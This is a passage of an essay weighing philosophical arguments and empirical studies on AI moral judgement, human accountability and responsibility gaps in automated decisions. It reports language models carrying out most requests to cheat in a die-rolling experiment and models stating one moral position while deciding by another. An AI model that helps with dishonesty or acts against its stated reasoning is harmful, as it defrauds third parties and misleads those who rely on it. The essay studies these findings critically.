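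Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum applied Smith's distinction to management in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people work out which values are at stake while making a decision, whereas reckoning needs its values fixed beforehand, as a form of data. They illustrate this with the COVID-19 pandemic. In some countries officials kept questioning the data and weighing the social costs of each measure, while in others they let the infection rate and the capacity of the health system determine what to do. The example shows how the two styles differ, but it is not evidence that the first group of countries decided better. Moser and colleagues also fear that relying on reckoning will change people's own morality, which is a separate concern from whether machines judge badly.

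### The argument in steps

These writers differ in detail, but the case against machine judgement usually has this form:

1. Nobody can write out ethical judgement in full as a set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules or optimise a measure.
3. Therefore a machine cannot judge ethically.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because the first premise excludes only rules, and under the second a machine can also work by optimising a measure such as profit or a weighted score. The argument needs the further premise that no measure can capture ethical judgement.

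The first premise is supported by **moral particularism**, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on a stock of general principles. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, argues that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it. For example, the fact that you borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you discover that he stole it from a library.

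John McDowell reached a similar view in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), and philosophers call his claim **uncodifiability**. He argued that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike a decent person as wrong. The manufacturer might adopt a rule that it keeps its promises to the union unless the company's survival is at risk. Then the union's members vote to release the company from its promise in return for better severance pay, so the board adds an exception. If it later emerges that managers hid a low estimate for the refit from the members before the vote, the board will have to qualify that exception too.

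A defender of rules can answer that each of these cases shows only that the first draft of the rule was incomplete. "Return things to their rightful owner" deals with the stolen book, and although nobody has finished the redrafting, nobody has proved that it must go on for ever. An organisation needs only the weaker claim that no existing code covers every case, which is hard to dispute. The first premise is therefore good enough for practical purposes, and the argument depends on the second.

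### Learning without written rules

When Weizenbaum wrote his book, most programs followed steps a programmer had written. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early departure from this approach, a program called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist worked through scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment. She scored how strongly each possible response bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. She then marked the response she thought right, and the program inferred a procedure that reproduced all her verdicts. Nobody wrote that procedure, but it was still a rule based on four numbers, so a consideration outside the four duties could not affect the result.

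Large language models do not have that restriction. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that until recently people expected machine ethics to require a moral theory written in code, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of a moral upbringing. Instead, developers trained models on huge amounts of internet text and then on instructions and human feedback. This was enough to produce moral reasoning of at least a certain kind and degree, without anyone having to list the circumstances in which borrowing a book is a reason to return it.

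This resembles the way McDowell's decent person learns. Children learn what "cruel" or "unfair" means from examples and correction, and then apply the words to new cases. They could not do so if the cases had nothing in common that a learner could detect. The claim that ethics cannot be codified is therefore a weak objection to a machine that learns from cases, though it is a good one to a machine that needs a code.

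Moser and colleagues reply that learning systems still depend on predefined rules, because people set the goal and categorise the data. They describe two kinds of machine learning, one that uses labelled examples and one that rewards progress towards a fixed goal. Language models do most of their early learning differently, by predicting the next word in text that nobody has labelled for the purpose. A broader version of the argument still holds, because people chose that objective and the computer optimises for it by arithmetic.

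But the broader form uses "rule" in a different sense from the first premise, which is about moral rules such as "keep your promises". The rules that govern a model's arithmetic have no moral content. On the ordinary scientific view of the brain, neurons follow physical laws too, so if a mind made of rule-governed parts could only apply a moral code and not judge ethically, the same would be true of people.

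Smith's objection avoids this difficulty because it concerns commitment, not rules. A model that recommends closing the plant has no stake in the outcome. If commitment is part of what "judgement" means, a machine without it never judges, but the board learns nothing from this about how good its recommendations are. If the lack of commitment makes the recommendations worse, researchers should be able to find signs of it, such as a system that never checks whether the saving of 40 million euros is real. They should look for the same signs in people, because directors also approve figures they have not checked.

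Dewey's point about values raises a more practical difficulty. The directors might hear from the town and realise that the plant's apprenticeship scheme matters a great deal, although nobody had put it on the list. A system that ranks options by weights fixed in January will miss this. An agent that reads the town's submissions can suggest adding the scheme, but it may still overlook what matters most. Some of the studies described below test whether agents can identify what matters most.

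### Values with no common scale

The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices lends support to the extra premise that no measure can capture ethical judgement. Two values are **incommensurable** if no single unit measures both. Money and a promise to 600 people are plausibly incommensurable, but some comparisons between them are still possible. Almost anyone can see, without a common unit, that saving 50 euros does not justify breaking the promise. Comparison becomes difficult when neither option seems better.

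Suppose the directors compare closing the plant with a refit that keeps the jobs but saves much less money. After a full discussion, they conclude that neither is better. A scrap dealer then offers another 100,000 euros for the machinery, so closure is slightly better than before. If the two options had been equally good, this small improvement would make closure the better choice. Few directors would decide that the offer settles the matter, so the options were not equally good. Chang calls such options **on a par**, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

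A system that gives each option a single score cannot represent parity. Since neither closure nor the refit is better, the system must score them equally. The dealer's extra money improves closure, so closure with the money must score higher than closure without it, and therefore higher than the refit. But the directors deny that closure with the money is better than the refit. McNaughton's percentages have the same problem, because they imply an exact rate at which a freer life for the South Vietnamese would make up for American humiliation.

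One reply is that one option may really be better and the directors cannot tell which, so a system with more precise weights might choose better than they can. This is plausible where they are unsure of the facts, such as the cost of the refit. It is less plausible where they know all the facts and still cannot say how much money a broken promise is worth, because it is unclear what the more precise weights would measure.

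A stronger reply to the argument is that a machine does not have to use a single score. It can compare the options on each value separately, discard any option that is worse than another in every respect, and report that the choice among the rest is unresolved. A language model can also set out the considerations in words without adding them up. Incommensurability is therefore an objection only to designs that combine the values into one score, though these are common because many companies want a single number on their dashboards.

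Somebody still has to pick one of the remaining options. According to Chang, people settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. If she is right, the merits of the options do not determine the choice, and a machine's choice would be no worse on the merits than a director's. It may still be right for a person to choose, because the commitment should belong to the company's own leaders, but that argument is about who should decide rather than what machines can do.

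### What people think of machine advice

Finding out how well current AI systems handle moral questions takes experiments as well as philosophy. The existing experiments measure different things, and some measure judgement only indirectly. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them in response to the considerations that matter. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision for which people would first need evidence of moral competence.

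*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the difficulties that Haas and colleagues found in testing for competence. One is the "facsimile problem", where a model's answer can look the same whether it reasoned about the case or reproduced patterns from its training data. Another is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one. The facsimile problem matters most for unusual decisions. A company would not mind much if a model copied a sensible answer to a familiar question about gifts from suppliers, but it could not rely on copying in a case unlike anything in the training data.

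In several studies, researchers simply asked people which advice they preferred. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports an experiment in which 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. The advice came either from GPT-4o or from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

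These ratings may depend on how well the advice reads. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher, but undergraduates had written the human ones. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes such results to writing style. The supposed author also matters, since participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of the actual author. Preference studies therefore show that a model can give moral advice that people find convincing, but not that the advice is right, and a board should be wary of treating the two as the same.

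Other researchers compare models' moral judgements with the public's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o and an older model on 60 situations that 940 people had also rated. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human averages, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar exaggeration in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where larger models' choices matched the majority's preferences almost without exception. If 60 per cent of the public favours one option and a model picks it every time, its decisions never reflect the view of the other 40 per cent.

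However, a model that departs from the average is not necessarily wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test with one in arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic.

### Finding and weighing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested reasoning more directly. They asked six language models and members of the public to say which features of a situation mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what overall judgement they supported, and what further information would help. Other people then compared pairs of answers. In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, no model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of these tasks. On identifying what mattered, GPT-4o's estimated score implies that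 its answers would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with the human answers.

Published scenarios make the task easier, because their writers have already removed the irrelevant details. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the morally important facts with other facts. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the equivalent of winning about 41 per cent of comparisons. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the public.

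The result matters because the directors needed this ability to notice the apprenticeship scheme. However, the gaps were modest, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The experiment is stronger evidence that tidy scenarios overstate models' ability than that models cannot recognise what matters.

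Zhu and Lazar studied newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Leading models had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points, by weight, in their written analyses. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

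Across 11 models, there were also 5,748 points that only the model had listed, against 2,542 that only the philosophers had. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers contributed slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878. A board that wants help listing considerations could use both models and philosophers.

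The evidence about weighing those considerations is weaker. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's own instructions, and it flagged 44 per cent of them as too specific. After the researchers had those criteria rewritten, the average score of the models' analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that badly drafted criteria had hidden much of the models' ability. They may be right, but on the rewritten criteria Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored only 89.9, so the test may have become too easy to identify good judgement. No philosopher wrote an analysis for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

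A model's analysis must be sound, and its decision must also follow from that analysis. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) cites a review which found that existing evaluations do not test whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which models stated one moral position and then decided in line with another. An organisation that tests a model only by asking about its principles will miss this mismatch.

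### A test of consistency

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking of values, which requires no answer key. If a model treats wounding people as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect for authority, it should treat wounding people as worse than disrespect for authority. This property is called transitivity, and no scale of wrongness could produce a set of choices that lacks it.

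The researchers asked five models which violation was worse in each of the 21 pairs formed from seven kinds of moral violation. They repeated this at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, giving 60 complete sets of choices. In 36 of the 60, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets met a stricter test, in which the model had to follow a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking.

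Thirty-six passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 pairs fit a ranking of seven items, so a model answering at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Swapping the two sentences in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second mildest.

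Chang's account might excuse some of this. If options are on a par, a person who has to choose may take the refit over the improved closure, the original closure over the refit, and the improved closure over the original. Those choices form a cycle, although none of them is a mistake. But parity is a poor explanation for Grok's reversal, which seems to have depended on which sentence came first.

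Averaging hid how inconsistent the models' moral rankings were. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest, much like most people's. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched the ranking from none of the individual sets. An organisation could still adopt an averaged moral ranking as a policy, but it could not rely on the model to follow it in the next case.

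The study's one large limitation is that it tested models without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use before they answer. The researchers switched it off because they needed the probabilities of a model's first word, which also meant they could not test Claude. Reasoning might make the choices more consistent, or it might produce better justifications for inconsistent ones. A company can run a simple version of the test by asking its system an important question with the options in both orders and reasoning on. If the answer changes, the system has no stable position for the board to rely on.

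### When people judge the same case

Wasson and colleagues note that presentation order also affects people's moral judgements, and that nobody has established whether it affects models more. People also disagree with one another. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority on which of two answers was better. That is only about nine percentage points higher than the average majority if eight people chose by tossing coins, which is about 64 per cent.

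Consulting experts does not remove ethical disagreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists differ about cases, principles and whole ethical theories. MedEthEx needed one definite verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous about imposing a prison sentence in only three of them.

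Such disagreement weakens any argument that compares a machine with an ideal human judge, because no organisation employs an ideal judge. It does not show that the machine is right, since a consistent system can repeat the same error in every case. The value of consistency also depends on the decision. If two employees commit the same misconduct and only one loses her job because a stricter manager heard her case, she has been treated unfairly, and a system that applied one standard to both would remove that unfairness. The company has no matching case that it must treat the same way as the plant closure. Two sensible boards could decide the closure differently, and the difference itself would wrong no one, so consistency would be a much weaker reason to let a machine decide.

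## Decisions that need a person to answer for them

Many people would object to a machine dismissing an employee or sentencing an offender, even if it chose as well as a good manager or judge, because they think a person has to answer for such a decision. The best-known statement of this view is on a slide usually dated to a 1979 IBM training session. The slide states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

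The conclusion follows only if accountability matters even when the decision is right. Philosophers and lawyers have given three reasons why it might: serious decisions should rest on reasons that somebody holds, organisations owe the people affected a human decision, and somebody must be able to take the blame for a mistake. Four decisions help to test these reasons. A company dismisses an employee for misconduct, a hospital chooses which of two patients gets its last ventilator, a court sentences an offender, and a governor shows an offender mercy. In each case, we assume that the machine would choose as well as a competent person, because if it would choose worse, that alone would be reason to object.

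### Reasons that somebody holds

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument against autonomous weapons in 2015 that does not depend on the weapons making mistakes. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, restates it: even if such weapons made moral decisions just as good as a human's, they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. In a form that also covers organisations, the argument runs:

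1. Whoever decides about someone's life or livelihood should act for the reasons that justify the decision.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons. Its output can only match what the reasons support.
3. Therefore there is a serious objection to letting a machine decide, even if it always chooses correctly.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the example of a racist soldier. He hates the people of a neighbouring country and joins the army when that country invades. He kills only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but he kills each of them out of hatred. Most people think something is wrong with sending him to fight, although a decent soldier would have chosen the same targets. They are also uneasy about a soldier who follows every rule but cannot see why killing is a grave matter. Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles this second soldier.

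Suppose, similarly, that an employee has stolen from the till and her manager dismisses her because he dislikes her accent. She deserves to lose the job but can still complain that he acted for a bad reason, whereas a machine has no reason. A prejudiced manager would probably have dismissed her on weaker evidence too, and that danger may explain most of the unease about this case. A company can test a machine for the same prejudice by changing the details in her file that suggest an accent and leaving the rest alone. If the recommendation never changes, the only remaining objection is that nobody had a reason for dismissing her, and it is much less clear that this wrongs her.

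Simpson concludes that the argument is unsound. The philosopher John Danaher's post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out an objection that drops the assumption that the person and the machine are equally accurate. In the example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield. A machine that cannot use moral reasons picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, anyone who prefers the soldier because he acts on moral reasons must accept 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves and colleagues concede some of this, and they accept that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh their objection. So the argument cannot support an absolute ban, though it could still decide between a person and a machine that are equally accurate.

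Somebody has also usually supplied the reasons earlier. Directors who decide that theft leads to dismissal have reasons for the rule, and a system that applies it carries out their judgement. Speed cameras work this way, and few drivers think a fine is void because no person disapproved of them at the time. But the directors' judgement doesn't cover a case that raises something they never considered. If an employee took the money to pay for a colleague's emergency medicine, for example, nobody has yet judged whether that matters.

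The argument's strength therefore depends on the decision. It is strongest for mercy, because an act is merciful partly because of the reason for it. If a clerk mistypes a date and a prisoner goes home early, he is lucky, but nobody has shown him mercy. Many philosophers think that punishment expresses condemnation, which would require somebody to do the condemning, although a legislature that fixes a penalty in advance may be enough. The argument is weakest for the ventilator. If the hospital gives it to the patient more likely to survive, the other patient's loss is the same whether or not a doctor made that judgment. For dismissals, the argument is stronger when someone is dismissed for theft, which involves an accusation, than when a redundancy is calculated from length of service.

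In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that soldiers agree to give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, since a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. Employees have made no such agreement about dismissal. But if a company promises its staff that a person will decide and then automates the decision, it breaks that promise. This objection would hold whether or not machines can act for reasons.

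### Whether people are entitled to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her. The flag was a mistake, and it came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example on the other side of his own argument. The case for a right to a human decision is roughly this:

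1. A person facing a serious decision is entitled to be heard, to receive reasons and to be treated as an individual.
2. Only a human decision-maker can provide these things.
3. Therefore the person is entitled to a human decision.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for the right. He considers decisions that public bodies make in large numbers and for which past data support good predictions, such as those on welfare claims and bail. He doubts that people value being heard by a human as much as the first two premises suggest. A busy official may rank an applicant quickly, and perhaps take a dislike to her, while others watch. A machine's indifference might be less demeaning. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener, when it serves no further purpose, may be a taste that the next generation will not share.

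He is no more persuaded by the demand for reasons. Officials often act without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A machine's decision also has reasons behind it, because people chose its goal, its training data and the facts it considers. This addresses the worry that the state is acting arbitrarily, but it does little to help Taylor, because the designers' reasons for checking applicants' backgrounds would not have told her why the check had flagged her.

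On individual treatment, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Similarly, stock might disappear from a warehouse where records show that nine of the ten people on the shift took some, but not which nine. A company that dismissed any one of them would be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would have the same evidence against an innocent worker as against a guilty one. The innocent worker is entitled to evidence about herself, but this does not entitle her to a human judge, because a machine can examine camera footage and a manager can rely on the statistics.

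Huq's most important objection is that human review may add more errors than it removes. He cites several studies in which officials made statistical forecasts of reoffending less accurate by overriding them. He also expects appeals from people who, unlike Taylor, were rightly refused. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors and expects them to present their cases just as earnestly. Wealth or education may also determine who appeals at all.

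Some invented figures show how this can happen. A system refuses housing to 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Two hundred appeal, including 30 of the 50. The reviewer corrects 80 per cent of those 30 wrongful refusals, which is 24 people, and wrongly grants housing to 20 per cent of the other 170, which is 34 people. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to 60, made up of 26 wrongful refusals and 34 wrongful grants. But this total counts both kinds of error equally. If leaving a family without housing is twice as bad as housing a family that does not qualify, the harm falls from 100 units to 86, and the review was worthwhile. Huq would reply that a wrongful grant can also take a home from a family that needs it, so the two harms may be closer to equal than they look. Settling the question requires knowing how long the queue for housing is.

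Huq's main example is sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines were in effect a simple algorithm, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq admits that disparity alone does not prove the new sentences are worse, since that depends on what punishment is for. Still, an offender who gets a harsh judge by chance may have good reason to prefer a decision not made by a human.

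He is too quick to argue that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody has a right to mercy. A prisoner may have no claim to a pardon and still have a claim that the person deciding be able to grant one. A system that reduced one sentence in ten at random would be lenient but not merciful, and one that reduced sentences for listed reasons would be applying a milder rule. But judges who can make exceptions can also make them for people they like, so a court that keeps this power has to watch how judges use it.

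Huq's analysis therefore weakens the case for a human decision in high-volume prediction but leaves much of it intact elsewhere. He accepts that a person might legitimately complain if an algorithm of the kind then in use decided a question of cause or values, and that machines may be just as unsuitable where the main purpose is to assign blame. A dismissal for misconduct involves both cause and blame. However, changes in AI since 2020 help his argument. The tools he described sorted people by a fixed set of facts, whereas a language model can read Taylor's explanation, ask her a question and check the answer. This makes premise 2 less plausible now.

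Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would mean testing and correcting the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets him as arguing that people should demand better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) disagree in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, arguing that the flaws of human decision-makers do not by themselves justify automation, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that overseeing whole systems is not enough and that individuals also need a right to challenge AI decisions. A right to challenge decisions meets Taylor's need more directly than a right to a human decision, because a human could have made the same mistake and refused to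 reopen the file.

Shany (2023) asks, as a lawyer would, how new human rights have won acceptance, looking at moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, a right to a human decision might win acceptance even though Huq could not derive it from first principles. European law already contains a limited version. But a right that rests largely on public preference also brings whatever harm that preference does. Huq recalls that in 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them.

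### Blame and the responsibility gap

The third argument returns to the IBM slide. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a **responsibility gap**, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. Older machines did what their makers designed them to do, so blame could pass to the maker, or to an operator who misused them. A machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline:

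1. When a serious decision wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can fairly blame.
2. People deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control every choice of a machine that learns.
4. The machine itself cannot bear blame, because nothing anyone does to it counts as punishment.
5. Therefore people should not leave serious decisions to such machines.

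Sparrow considered each candidate for blame. If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target. If neither is to blame, the only remaining candidate is the weapon itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the fourth premise, arguing that a useful military robot will sometimes err and so should be able to recognise human blame and respond to it. Such a robot might well improve, but a widow who wants somebody to answer for her husband's death is unlikely to be satisfied that the robot has been updated.

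A more promising reply is that the people who build and deploy the machine remain responsible. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre separates cases by what they knew. If programmers reward a weapon for killing civilians who get in its way, they are responsible for the crimes that follow, and so are officials who deploy it knowing this. A responsibility gap is most plausible when those who deployed the weapon did not know it could commit a war crime. Even then, they may have been negligent. If a hospital installs a ventilator-allocation system without testing it on disabled patients, and the system undervalues their lives, not knowing about the flaw does not excuse the hospital.

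This reply shrinks the gap over time. Once a company knows that its dismissal system wrongly accuses about 1 employee in 200, it can no longer call the next wrongful accusation unforeseeable. It chose to run the risk, even though it could not know which employee would be accused. The gap then covers only rare harms that careful people could not have expected, which organisations already face. A sensible manager may promote a reliable deputy who then does something inexplicable, although in that case others can blame the deputy.

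How much that difference matters depends on what blame is for. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, particularly over reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If blame exists to secure compensation and prevent a repetition, a company can pay and change its system, and there need be no responsibility gap. If blame exists to give the injured person someone to resent, payment from a company may still leave her without such a person. Simpson and Müller (2015) reject Sparrow's starting point in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, arguing that the crucial moral question about killer robots is whether they distribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. A patient might likewise prefer a hospital with fewer deaths to one where she could always identify who was to blame.

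The gap has caused less difficulty in law than in philosophy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's statements before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal member understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. In February 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

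The ruling comes from a small-claims body and binds no other court, and the chatbot gave wrong information rather than deciding anything. But the case shows that an organisation can be legally responsible even when nobody identifies a guilty employee. Moffatt did not have to show who had written the answer, or whether anybody could have predicted it. The IBM author is right that a computer cannot be held accountable, but this proves less than it seems to, because a company can be held accountable for what its computer does. Where the law requires personal guilt, as criminal law often does, the gap in responsibility is harder to close.

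In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can help people with tragic choices. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, as when two patients need one ventilator. Danaher says people cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Each response has drawbacks, and passing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, but this relieves people only if they accept that nobody is to blame for the outcome, so the relief depends on leaving the responsibility gap open.

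The argument applies to the doctor at the bedside. Some hospitals already spare her the choice by giving it to a triage officer who is treating neither patient, and a machine would spare that officer too. The argument does not apply to the people who decided how many ventilators to buy or which patients should have priority. If the machine's role let them avoid blame as well, the hospital would have less reason to prevent the next shortage. It also does not apply to dismissal or sentencing, where the decision is often unpleasant without being tragic. A manager's distress at dismissing someone may be what should make him check the evidence again.

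### The person nearest the machine

An organisation that wants to avoid a gap in responsibility can put a person next to the machine and make that person responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, much of the attention went to the operators or pilots, whom complex automation had confused.

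One of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company and charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job in which she did nothing for hours and then had seconds to act.

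Elish's idea is a reason not to apply the argument from blame hastily. Adding a person provides someone to blame, but the blame is fair only if that person knew enough and had enough power to act. Otherwise the organisation has made them a scapegoat, which is arguably worse than having nobody to blame because it does further harm.

The same problem arises in office work when a person signs off on a machine's choice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to speed up rulings on unemployment benefits. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and a human referee reviews the recommendation. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees sign the recommendation if they agree with it, but if they disagree they have to revise it, and the department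 then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may be a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it also makes disagreement slower and more conspicuous than agreement.

If the referee has only five minutes, the signature probably achieves little beyond giving the claimant a name to put on an appeal. The referee must understand the evidence to have their own reasons for a refusal, and the claimant has had a human decision only if someone understood what she said at the hearing and could still have changed the result. Lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long American patients will need nursing care, raise a similar doubt about who made the decision.

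How much work a person must do before signing depends on the decision. A manager who has read the file, listened to the employee and felt free to say no can properly sign a dismissal that a machine proposed. In the ventilator case, a doctor's signature in the last thirty seconds adds little, and senior staff would do better to sign the criteria for priority beforehand and defend them in public. A judge who signs a sentence she cannot explain has not condemned anyone. A governor who signs 500 pardons from a machine's list without considering the cases may be adopting a humane policy, but can hardly have shown mercy to the people pardoned.

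### Delegation and dishonesty

Experiments suggest that handing over a task can also change what people are willing to ask for, whereas these arguments rest on the assumption that the person stays the same. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues report 13 experiments in which people could gain by cheating.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The true rolls added up to 35 and the maximum was 60, so complete dishonesty earned an extra 25 cents. One group did the reporting themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 as a 2. Others chose a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, for the program to learn from. The rest set a dial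 with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| They chose example data for the program | about 50% |
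| They set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest each kind of instruction makes people feel. Someone who writes "report 6 when the roll is 1" has to see themselves as a cheat, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest and a person who chose the middle may not have thought of it as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels. The same reasoning applies to vague instructions in organisations. A board that tells an agent to cut costs by 10 per cent, without setting any rules, can later be sincerely surprised at how the agent did it.

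The third study compared how human and machine agents responded to written instructions. About a quarter of the 390 people giving instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. Three of the four language models carried out 98 per cent of the requests for complete cheating, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, carried out 79 per cent. But many of the 975 human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they lost money by doing so.

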